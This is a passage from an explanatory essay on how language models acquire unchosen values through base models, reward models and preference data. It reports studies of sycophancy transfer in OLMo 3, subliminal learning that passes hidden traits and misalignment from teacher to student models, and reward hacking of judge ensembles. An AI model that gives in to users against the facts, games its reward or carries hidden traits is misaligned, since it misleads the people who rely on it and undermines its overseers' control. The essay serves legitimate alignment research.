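If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they were built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model assigned to them as answers. The pattern matched that of the reward models, including the reversal. It appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers had built the reward models, and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

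They also looked for the largest differences between the two families without choosing words in advance. If we rearrange the formula for the optimal policy, we get the reward that would turn one given model, π₁, into another, π₂:

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x)/π₁(y | x)) + c(x).

With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the answers with the highest r are those that are most probable under Llama relative to Gemma. But junk tokens can easily rank first. If Gemma gives a fragment of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million, the ratio is 10,000, though neither model would ever produce the fragment. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm of the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If Gemma gives a word 60 percent and Llama gives it 10 percent, the word now scores −0.63, while the code fragment scores practically zero.

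To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer such questions with words about authority, like "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this version with the original Gemma, the measure's top ten words were the ten used in training.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first among the tokens that Llama 3.2 3B favored over Gemma 2 2B, and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. These comparisons matter because size could have explained some of the earlier result, in which three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The 21 pairings are much weaker evidence than 21 independent confirmations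 would be, because they all compare the same two families on one question, and models in a family usually share much of their training data and methods.

An inherited leaning in the reward model can add to the leaning that the KL penalty already preserves in the policy. Suppose a policy starts with odds of 3 to 1 for an answer that emphasizes relationships over one that emphasizes independence. If a reward model built from the same base model scores the first answer 0.1 higher, training with β at 0.05 raises the odds to about 22 to 1. If the developers build the reward model from a different model family, training can push the policy toward a leaning that neither the raters nor the policy's base model had.

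### Training two reward models on identical data

Public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings on the same comparisons. They used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 pairs, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the exhaustive search on it.

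On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few copies and leveled off about a third of the way through training. As the models moved toward each other, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "decision". But at the end of training, the Llama-based model still ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model did.

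Training on more comparisons left smaller gaps, and the choice of dataset made little difference. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap did not narrow on the Skywork data and may have widened, and the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models remained after 106,000 comparisons.

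These runs are the study's best evidence that the base model causes the difference, since nothing else varied. But they are small, and each combination of base model and dataset seems to have had only one run with a fixed random seed, so we can't tell how much a new seed would change the gap. The 100,000 figure comes from one pair of small models and one pair of values, so we shouldn't treat it as a general threshold.

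The largest dataset gives the most striking result, but also the hardest one to interpret. Christian and colleagues examined Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap between them. That team had used an unusual method. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, worried that training a new output layer would distort useful features from pretraining. They kept the original layer for producing text alongside the new one for scores, and trained the network to do both:

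total loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss.

The second term is meant to preserve features of the base model, and it may well have preserved the leaning toward agency or communion too, a possibility Christian and colleagues raise. So the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would fail to remove the gap in an ordinarily trained reward model. Yang and colleagues also trained the two models that scored "LOVE" and "freedom" highest in the 2025 study, and their method may have made that contrast unusually sharp. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because seven of the ten public reward models, and all those in the controlled experiment, were trained without it.

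With 40,000 training pairs, the method that preserved those features raised accuracy on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers from 70.3 to 78.7 percent. Removing everything a reward model inherits would probably make it worse at judging unfamiliar answers, so developers would need to remove only the unwanted leanings.

### How far one-word answers can take us

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and a reward model's scores for such odd responses may not predict its scores for ordinary ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives a reason for this concern. It tested five reward models on moral questions by scoring short items as replies to a fixed yes-or-no question. On one set of items, their accuracy rose from 42–59 percent to 69–79 percent when the prompt included an instruction suited to the task. On a test of stereotypes,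 one model differed from the other four under the original format but resembled them under the new one, so a difference between reward models can come from the format of the test.

The 54 questions in Christian and colleagues' study offer limited protection against this because they are variations on two questions. They combine a few adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good" and their opposites) with a few endings and a few ways of asking for one word. The 2025 study also used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, which helps somewhat. Scoring full-length answers to realistic requests, such as advice about whether to take a job far from one's family, would be more informative.

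How often a reward model sides with a mistaken user also varies with its base model, but in one study the training pipeline apparently mattered more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models trained with the same pipeline on different base models. They took questions that each model could answer correctly by itself and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B sided with the user 31 percent of the time, and the version based on Qwen3 8B did so 24 percent of the time. A reward model from another developer, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, did so 58 percent of the time. We therefore shouldn't assume that every bias in a reward model comes from pretraining.

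### Is the base model breaking a tie?

The leaning toward love or freedom looks like a silent feature, because raters who compare two explanations of photosynthesis or two pieces of code are not choosing between relationships and independence. In the linear model, however, the weight on a perfectly silent feature would never change, whereas here more data did reduce the gap.

One possible reason is that the feature is only nearly silent. Suppose a fraction f of the pairs differ in how much they emphasize independence, and those pairs pull every reward model toward the same weight. In the linear model with small margins and a constant step size, the gap between two reward models after n comparisons is roughly

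gap(n) = gap(0) · exp(−c · f · n),

where c depends on the step size. If f is zero, the gap never changes. If one pair in a hundred is informative, closing the gap takes a hundred times as many comparisons as it would if every pair were. This could explain why larger datasets helped.

It does not explain why the gap stopped narrowing in the Skywork runs. The gap had leveled off by a third of the way through training, when the models, at 16 comparisons per step, had seen only about 50,000 of the 77,000 pairs. Perhaps the training program was lowering the step size by then, as many programs do. Or the early narrowing may have had little to do with raters' views on love and freedom. Learning to score answers changes features throughout the network, and this could have disturbed both models' inherited leanings before they began learning finer distinctions.

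Researchers could test these explanations by removing all pairs that differ in agency or communion and retraining both reward models on the rest. If the gap still narrowed, the cause would have to be features that share parameters. Otherwise, the removed pairs must have caused the original narrowing. Christian and colleagues don't report how often the pairs differed in this way, so for now the case for calling this difference a silent feature rests on what such datasets usually contain.

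Something other than the designers' intent seems to have settled the matter. One objection to the argument's second step was that developers choose a base model knowing roughly what its habits are. Here they could hardly have known, because researchers found the difference only by searching the reward models' whole vocabularies. A developer who picked Gemma over Llama for its accuracy or its license also got a leaning toward communion. These experiments don't show whether ranking "love" above "freedom" amounts to valuing love more.

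The comparisons introduce other leanings. The reward models in the 2025 study gave very low scores to some neutral words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that those words appear mostly in responses that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, the reward models learned a spurious feature from the comparison data, and a base model with different pretraining might have learned it too.

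### Reward models that differ only by chance

Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, design and instruction tuning, any of which could matter. An older study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), removed those differences by pretraining five copies of T5, an early Google language model, with different random seeds. The seed set each copy's starting weights and which part of the same text collection it read. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying the seed, for a total of 25 for each task and model size.

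The 25 reward models performed almost the same on new comparisons of the same kind as the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged when researchers used them to choose among a policy's outputs or to train the policy. Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different best answers more than half the time. The reward models disagreed more about the policy's outputs after reinforcement learning than before, and those with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than those that started from the same pretrained model.

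This fits the earlier results on seeds in BERT. It also shows why the disagreement matters for training: optimizing for high scores moves the policy away from the kind of text on which the reward models agree. On the text it moves toward, the comparisons no longer determine the scores, so the policy ends up tuned to whatever its particular reward model happened to learn.

T5 is small and old, but the study is still valuable because it shows that even models pretrained on the same kind of text can differ by chance. Christian and colleagues' results concern a more systematic influence. The love-and-freedom gap appeared across several sizes and minor releases of Llama 3 and several sizes of Gemma 2, which would be surprising if random seeds alone caused it.

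### What averaging several reward models can fix

Combining several reward models into an ensemble should cancel out some of their mistakes if each model makes different ones. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time, using the mean of their scores, the median, or a more cautious rule that lowers the score when the models disagree.

The researchers first had to deal with the prompt-dependent constant, which is harmless with only one reward model. If one reward model in a group adds 10 to every answer on a certain prompt and another subtracts 10, the median or minimum of the group's scores becomes meaningless. The researchers added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the scores of the two answers in each pair toward zero, which determines the constant.

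Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members had different pretraining seeds. The researchers used the largest reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, then used an even larger reward model to compare those picks with ordinary outputs.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate over ordinary outputs |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five that share a pretrained copy | 87.3% |
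| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

A simple calculation shows why the gains are limited. Suppose each reward model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n reward models is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If the errors are independent, averaging five reward models cuts the variance to 0.2 of a single model's. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, five models cut it only to 0.6, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with suitable reward models, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, but notes that reward models built from the same base model tend to share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges reveals the errors specific to each judge but none of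 the errors they all share.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that reward models shared, one of which is especially relevant to open choices. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of preferred answers and about 8 percent of rejected answers were lists, so on average the raters did not favor lists. But after reinforcement learning, about half of the outputs were lists for policies trained with three of the five reward models, and also for those trained with the ensemble. The equal percentages don't prove that the raters were indifferent, since they might have liked lists for some questions and disliked them for others. Still, whatever caused the shift toward lists affected several reward models with different pretraining seeds, so averaging could not remove it.

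Using judges from unrelated model families doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on math problems, with a reward based on whether four language models from different families judged the solution correct. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising.

An ensemble of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models might well end up between love and freedom, which would make the outcome depend less on any one base model. But nobody chose either leaning, so there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is what the raters wanted. Adding a Qwen-based model would also shift it toward communion.

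### A political leaning from apolitical facts

Political leaning can also be a feature that the training data doesn't address. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts. They searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2 percent of one dataset and under 1 percent of each of the others. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

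In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the difference usually grew with model size. The difference was largest on topics such as labor unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Since the training data contained almost nothing about politics, the raters' or designers' political views can't easily explain the result.

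Style might explain the political leaning. If false statements in the training data contain more negations, and right-leaning statements do too, the reward model could penalize both for their negations. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the leaning on one of the four datasets, a set of facts written by language models, but showed no clear relationship to the results on the other three.

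Another possibility is that pretraining connects truth with certain political positions. A network trained on a lot of scientific writing may represent "the climate is warming" and "we should cut emissions" as closely related, so that training it to reward one also leads it to reward the other. This would explain the strong results on climate and energy, but it is less clear why it would apply to labor unions. GPT-3.5 also wrote the test statements, and may have written more convincing ones for the left. All 12 combinations used Pythia, a family of models pretrained on the same data, so they can't show whether different pretraining would produce a different leaning.

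Inheritance from pretraining can't fully explain political leanings in chatbots. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and others, which found that base models tend to lean further right and move left after fine-tuning. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) presents the leaning as an inevitable result of alignment. If training toward harmlessness and honesty does favor left-leaning answers, those answers would earn more reward, so this would not be a choice between equally rewarded behaviors. The size of the leaning is uncertain. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), later studies confirm that models lean left, but find that earlier tests exaggerated the leaning and that small changes in the questions shift the results.

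### Which stage sets a policy's values?

The policy may also keep values from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

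Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, contains mostly neutral answers on these topics. Training Llama 3 3B on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model, contains mostly supportive answers, and Llama 3 3B became more supportive after training on it. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the changes in stance were unintended.

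Preference training then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the two responses in a typical pair differ in style or length but express nearly the same values, which closely matches the account of silent features. To test this explanation, they had a language model write two new responses to each of 9,453 prompts from existing preference datasets, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting response as preferred in one condition and the opposing response in another. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer about immigration, in percentage points.

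| Training method | Ordinary pairs (UltraFeedback) | Opposed pairs, supportive answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a separate reward model | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model | +18 | +15 |

The DPO results mostly fit the explanation. Ordinary pairs barely changed the probability of a supportive answer, while opposed pairs raised it a lot. But ordinary pairs also made neutral answers 12 points less likely and opposing answers 10 points more likely. The PPO and SimPO results fit less well, because opposed pairs produced no larger change than ordinary ones. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow more change. They think SimPO stops early because further change does little to improve its objective once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. So a value can persist because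 the data don't bear on it, or because the algorithm limits how much the policy changes even when they do.

The changes from ordinary pairs were also larger than the paper's phrase "minimal to no value drift" suggests. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO by 20, though these shifts were smaller than the largest effects of fine-tuning. If few of the pairs differed in stance, the shifts must have come from those few or from other features that go along with a supportive tone.

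Google DeepMind found similar evidence in commercial models. It gave supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the finished products. The fine-tuned versions scored much like the finished products on tests of refusals, responses to dilemmas and cheating on a coding task. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The result also doesn't establish that the training after fine-tuning rewarded the alternatives equally, because developers may have aimed both stages at the same behavior, leaving the later stage little to change.

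Stances on immigration are easy to classify, but many values show up only in how a model balances one aim against another. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied one such balance. Imagine that a friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. You could say it was terrible, that it was amazing, or that it "wasn't amazing". Psychologists explain people's choices with a model in which the value of saying u is

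U(u) = w₁ · (how well u informs) + w₂ · (how good u makes the listener feel) + w₃ · (how u makes the speaker look),

where looking good means coming across as having the right mix of honesty and kindness. From a language model's choices among eight such phrases, the researchers estimated its three weights.

The researchers trained eight models, one for every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The weight the models gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of preference training. The datasets had recognizable effects. For example, models trained on the one that emphasizes harmlessness generally gave more weight to the listener's feelings. But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen still put more weight on informing and less on appearances than Llama did.

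Christian and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reward models, with large changes early in training and a gap that remained. Murthy and colleagues' runs made only one pass through the preference data, and longer training might have brought the base models closer together. One measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, did converge under PPO, where all four models ended up near the same value. Under DPO, Qwen stayed almost entirely on the side of honesty. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is based on Llama 3, so the value on which the policies converged may partly reflect ArmoRM's base model as well as the raters' preferences.

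## Traits passed on through preference data that look neutral

Preference data, like pretraining, can give a model leanings that nobody chose. Developers often have other language models write the responses in this data or judge which response is better. The model being trained can then pick up those models' traits, even when people reading the data can find no sign of them.

### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

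The best evidence from a real training pipeline concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers published their training data and a copy of the model from each stage of post-training. They asked a model factual multiple-choice questions and challenged its correct answers without proposing another, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." Their sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of these exchanges where the model switches to a wrong answer. They averaged it over 11 challenges, using 1,000 questions that every model in the study could answer.

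For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate rose from 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 32 percent after DPO, then stayed at about that level through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

The DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses, because the developers assumed the larger model's would be better. In most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The rate was 35 percent (38 percent in the paper's appendix) after training only on the Qwen pairs and 21 percent after training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

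Blank and colleagues had a language model check how often responses agreed with users, and it found agreement in about 6 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred only 11 percent of the time, so if anything the data rewarded correcting users. Users corrected the model on a factual matter in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and in those both responses did what the user asked.

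The choice of which models wrote the preferred and rejected responses strongly affected the trained model's sycophancy rate. When the researchers swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. They then trained 15 more models on the same prompts, using different pairs of writers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variance in the trained models' rates.

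The pattern also held for Tülu 3, another open pipeline. Training on its official DPO data lowered the rate from 11 to 7 percent, but training on new responses that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote to the same prompts raised it to 27 percent.

### Why a ratio should matter

DPO's implicit reward explains the form of the regression. Suppose model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one, and someone sees two responses to a prompt, y₁ and y₂, without their labels. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y₁ is the preferred one is

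P(y₁ preferred) = σ( ln(p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)) − ln(p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)) ),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that C and R would write y. DPO's own prediction has the same form, with implicit rewards in place of the logarithms, so its loss is lowest when a response's implicit reward equals ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The policy learns to favor whatever the model that wrote the chosen answers (C) does more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones (R), whether or not it makes an answer better. If C opens 20 percent of its answers with a summary and R only 10 percent, opening with a summary earns a reward of ln 2, or about 0.7. Qwen3-32B backs down in 13.6 percent of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6 percent. If the same reasoning applies to backing down, that behavior earns a reward of about 3.1 when Qwen3-32B is C and Qwen3-0.6B is R, and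 about −3.1 when the labels are swapped.

The derivation doesn't quite show this, because it determines the reward only for the kinds of response in the dataset, which has almost no users disputing facts. To end up with such a reward, the model in training has to generalize from how Qwen3-32B explains photosynthesis or writes code to how Qwen3-32B behaves when challenged. The regression suggests that something like this happens.

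The ratio also multiplies the model's starting odds, so a trained model can become more sycophantic than either writer. When Qwen3-14B, whose sycophancy rate was 5.3 percent, wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the trained model's rate was 36.5 percent.

Any method that trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses should have a similar effect. Blank and colleagues tried six such methods besides DPO, and all gave rates between 32 and 45 percent, although the model with the highest rate gave no readable answer to about half the challenges. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gave a rate of 21 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. It trains the model to imitate Qwen3-32B without showing how Qwen3-32B's responses differ from Qwen3-0.6B's.

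### Sycophancy or size?

Larger models in the study tended to be more sycophantic, so the regression could reflect size or general ability instead. The useful cases are the four in which the smaller writer was more sycophantic. The table shows them along with the original Qwen pairing and its reversal. Before DPO, the rate was 12.5 percent.

| Wrote preferred responses | Wrote rejected responses | Writers' own rates | Trained model's rate |
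|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |

With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B as writers, the result fits an explanation based on size, because preferring the larger model's responses doubled the sycophancy rate even though that model was slightly less sycophantic. With the OLMo 2 writers, the result fits an explanation based on the writers' own sycophancy. Across all 16 models trained on a single pair of writers, each explanation predicts the direction of change correctly 14 times. Using the writers' sizes in the regression instead of their sycophancy rates fits the same 16 models slightly better, with an R-squared of about 0.82 against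 0.77.

The experiments therefore show that the choice of writers strongly affects how sycophantic the trained model becomes, but they do not show that the writers' own sycophancy is the cause. Perhaps larger models follow instructions better, and a model that learns this from them also becomes more likely to obey a challenge such as "Correct yourself immediately."

The 0.6 percent rate after the label swap also overstates how well the model held on to correct answers. It rarely gave in to a vague objection, but when a challenge named a specific wrong answer, it gave in 82 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent before DPO. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56 to 39 percent, partly because it often wrote replies too long for the test to score.

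### A choice settled by authorship

The Qwen pairs are not ties, since a model with 32 billion parameters usually gives a better answer than one with 0.6 billion. They are neutral only about how to respond when a user objects. But the sycophancy rate more than doubled, which would not happen if the pairs had no bearing on sycophancy, so some feature that differs between the paired answers must have caused the increase.

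Authorship is the obvious candidate, because in the Qwen pairs anything that marks a response as Qwen3-32B's predicts the label perfectly. If the features behind that model's writing style overlap with those behind its readiness to give way, rewarding the style also strengthens that readiness. This is a spurious correlation of the general kind that Moya and colleagues analyze, except that the unwanted behavior never appears in the data.

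By the earlier test, this was also an open choice. A policy that wrote just like Qwen3-32B on the training prompts but stood firm when challenged would lose no reward, because those prompts hardly ever include a challenge. I therefore count this result as support for the second step of the argument, that something other than the designers' intent settles such choices. Unlike a taste for the word "freedom", the result matters to anyone who relies on the model for facts.

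### Subliminal learning

A cleaner experiment would use two writers that differ only in the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues did nearly this in 2025, when they discovered an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

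Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input x, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η·J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, we take the dot product with Δ:

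Δ · η·J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η·‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever x is about. If the two models start from different weights, their derivatives don't match and the guarantee no longer holds.

This argument applies to teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation for teachers instructed to love owls. The instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and a student trained on the numbers the teacher generates learns to add a similar vector. Another model would represent owls in a different direction, so training it on the same numbers would transfer little of the trait.

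A student model can pick up a teacher's trait without sharing its starting weights, but the effect is far stronger when both start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer without one. They ran thousands of experiments on small models whose pretraining differed in controlled ways. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97 percent of students favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19 percent of students did so, with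 a median increase of 0.8 points.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about its favorite animal when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 percent without one. The effect vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

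Ordinary prose can also transmit a preference. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained suspicious words. A student model trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was 18 points when the sentences disparaged dolphins, for instance as vicious bullies. Eagles gave similar results with smaller increases. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

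### Labels from a biased judge

In all of these experiments, the student imitated text that the teacher had written. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge's choices alone can pass on a trait. A neutral model wrote continuations of number sequences, and a second copy of it, instructed to love a certain animal, chose between them. No continuation was better than another in any ordinary sense, so these pairs are much closer to true ties than the OLMo 3 data.

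DPO on the judge's labels generally made the student favor the judge's animal more, and DPO on the reversed labels made it favor that animal less. The gap between the two students was about 13 points for cats and for lions, but only about 1 point for pandas. A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect under supervised fine-tuning but weakened it under DPO. When the judge gave its verdicts in text, as AI judges usually do, the effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction. The study shows that preference labels can carry a trait, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary AI judges often pass on their traits.

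Preference labels can convey a favorite animal even though each answers only one yes-or-no question. Three such answers are enough to pick out one animal from the five in the test, and the DPO runs used up to 30,000 labels. The continuations were tied in quality, but the labels were consistently biased toward whatever the judge's instruction made it favor. Raters' bias toward familiar text similarly makes the reward slightly wrong when responses are tied in quality.

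Reinforcement learning can transmit a judge's preference too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train students that wrote only invented syllables or numbers and received only a judge's scores. Each comparison used two students with the same starting weights, whose judges favored different animals. The researchers established transfer in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were tiny. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically changed by about 7 percent, and the animal that a student named rarely changed.

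To confirm the cause, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared. They also detected no transfer when they built the judge from a different model than the student. With judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, they established transfer in 7 of 12 settings, and in 4 of those it also appeared in the student's answers. By the end of training, two of the students had moved away from what their judge favored, so a judge's trait can influence a student without the student simply copying it.

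### What single examples can reveal

Someone who reads preference data one pair at a time can catch a false statement, open flattery, or a label that rewards "Confidence: 95%", but not a correlation spread over thousands of pairs. Suppose a teacher's trait makes it write numbers above 500 in 52 percent of cases instead of 50. Nobody could detect this in a sequence of ten numbers, but across 10,000 such sequences the excess would be about 13 times the typical chance variation.

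Some of the signals in these experiments were roughly of this kind. Kim and Choi found that judges scored syllables higher when they shared letters with the favored animal's name, and that the judges' preferences among numbers depended on size. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in three Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models, so the OLMo students must rely on subtler patterns.

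Blank and colleagues tried to find the pairs responsible for OLMo 3's sycophancy. They used a method that looks for pairs whose two responses differ, inside the network, in the same direction as the change that DPO produced. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs had cut a different unwanted behavior by 63 percent, but removing 60,000 pairs barely reduced the sycophancy. Every pair may contribute a little, in which case any large remainder would still have most of the effect. Consistent with this, training on random samples of the Qwen pairs raised the sycophancy rate gradually, from 14 percent with 10,000 pairs to 27 percent with 50,000 and 33 percent with 100,000.

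Filtering might even create a signal of the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports on filters that removed 39 to 84 percent of biased teachers' outputs but almost none of neutral teachers' outputs. Which prompts remain then depends on the teacher's trait, so the selection as a whole could reveal the trait even if every remaining example passes inspection. The study doesn't establish that traits transferred this way, and with larger models they still transferred when the filter kept most of the data.

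Searching a dataset as a whole is more promising. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for the system prompt that makes a model best at predicting the data. If a model with a hidden instruction wrote the data, no other prompt can give better predictions on average than that instruction. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered prompt named the favorite animal of the model that wrote them. The method also worked on preference data they had built to carry sycophancy or misalignment, and it rarely raised a false alarm on random samples of ordinary preference data. But they tested whether it finds traits only on datasets made for the purpose. Nobody planted anything in the OLMo 3 data, so there may be no single instruction to recover.

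The most useful clue about the Qwen pairs is the source of the responses rather than their text, because one model wrote every preferred response and another wrote every rejected one. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers could record which model produced their data and test that model for unwanted traits. Such testing would have flagged Qwen3-32B, which was more than 20 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. But it would have raised no concern about preferring Qwen3-14B's responses to Qwen3-4B's, even though doing so doubled the trained model's sycophancy rate.

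## When a leftover disposition counts as a value

The third step of the argument is that some of the tendencies left over from training are values. A favorite number, a favorite animal and a habit of giving in to users are all tendencies, but they don't seem equally serious. Before asking whether training produces values by accident, we need a way to tell values from other tendencies.

### Four tests

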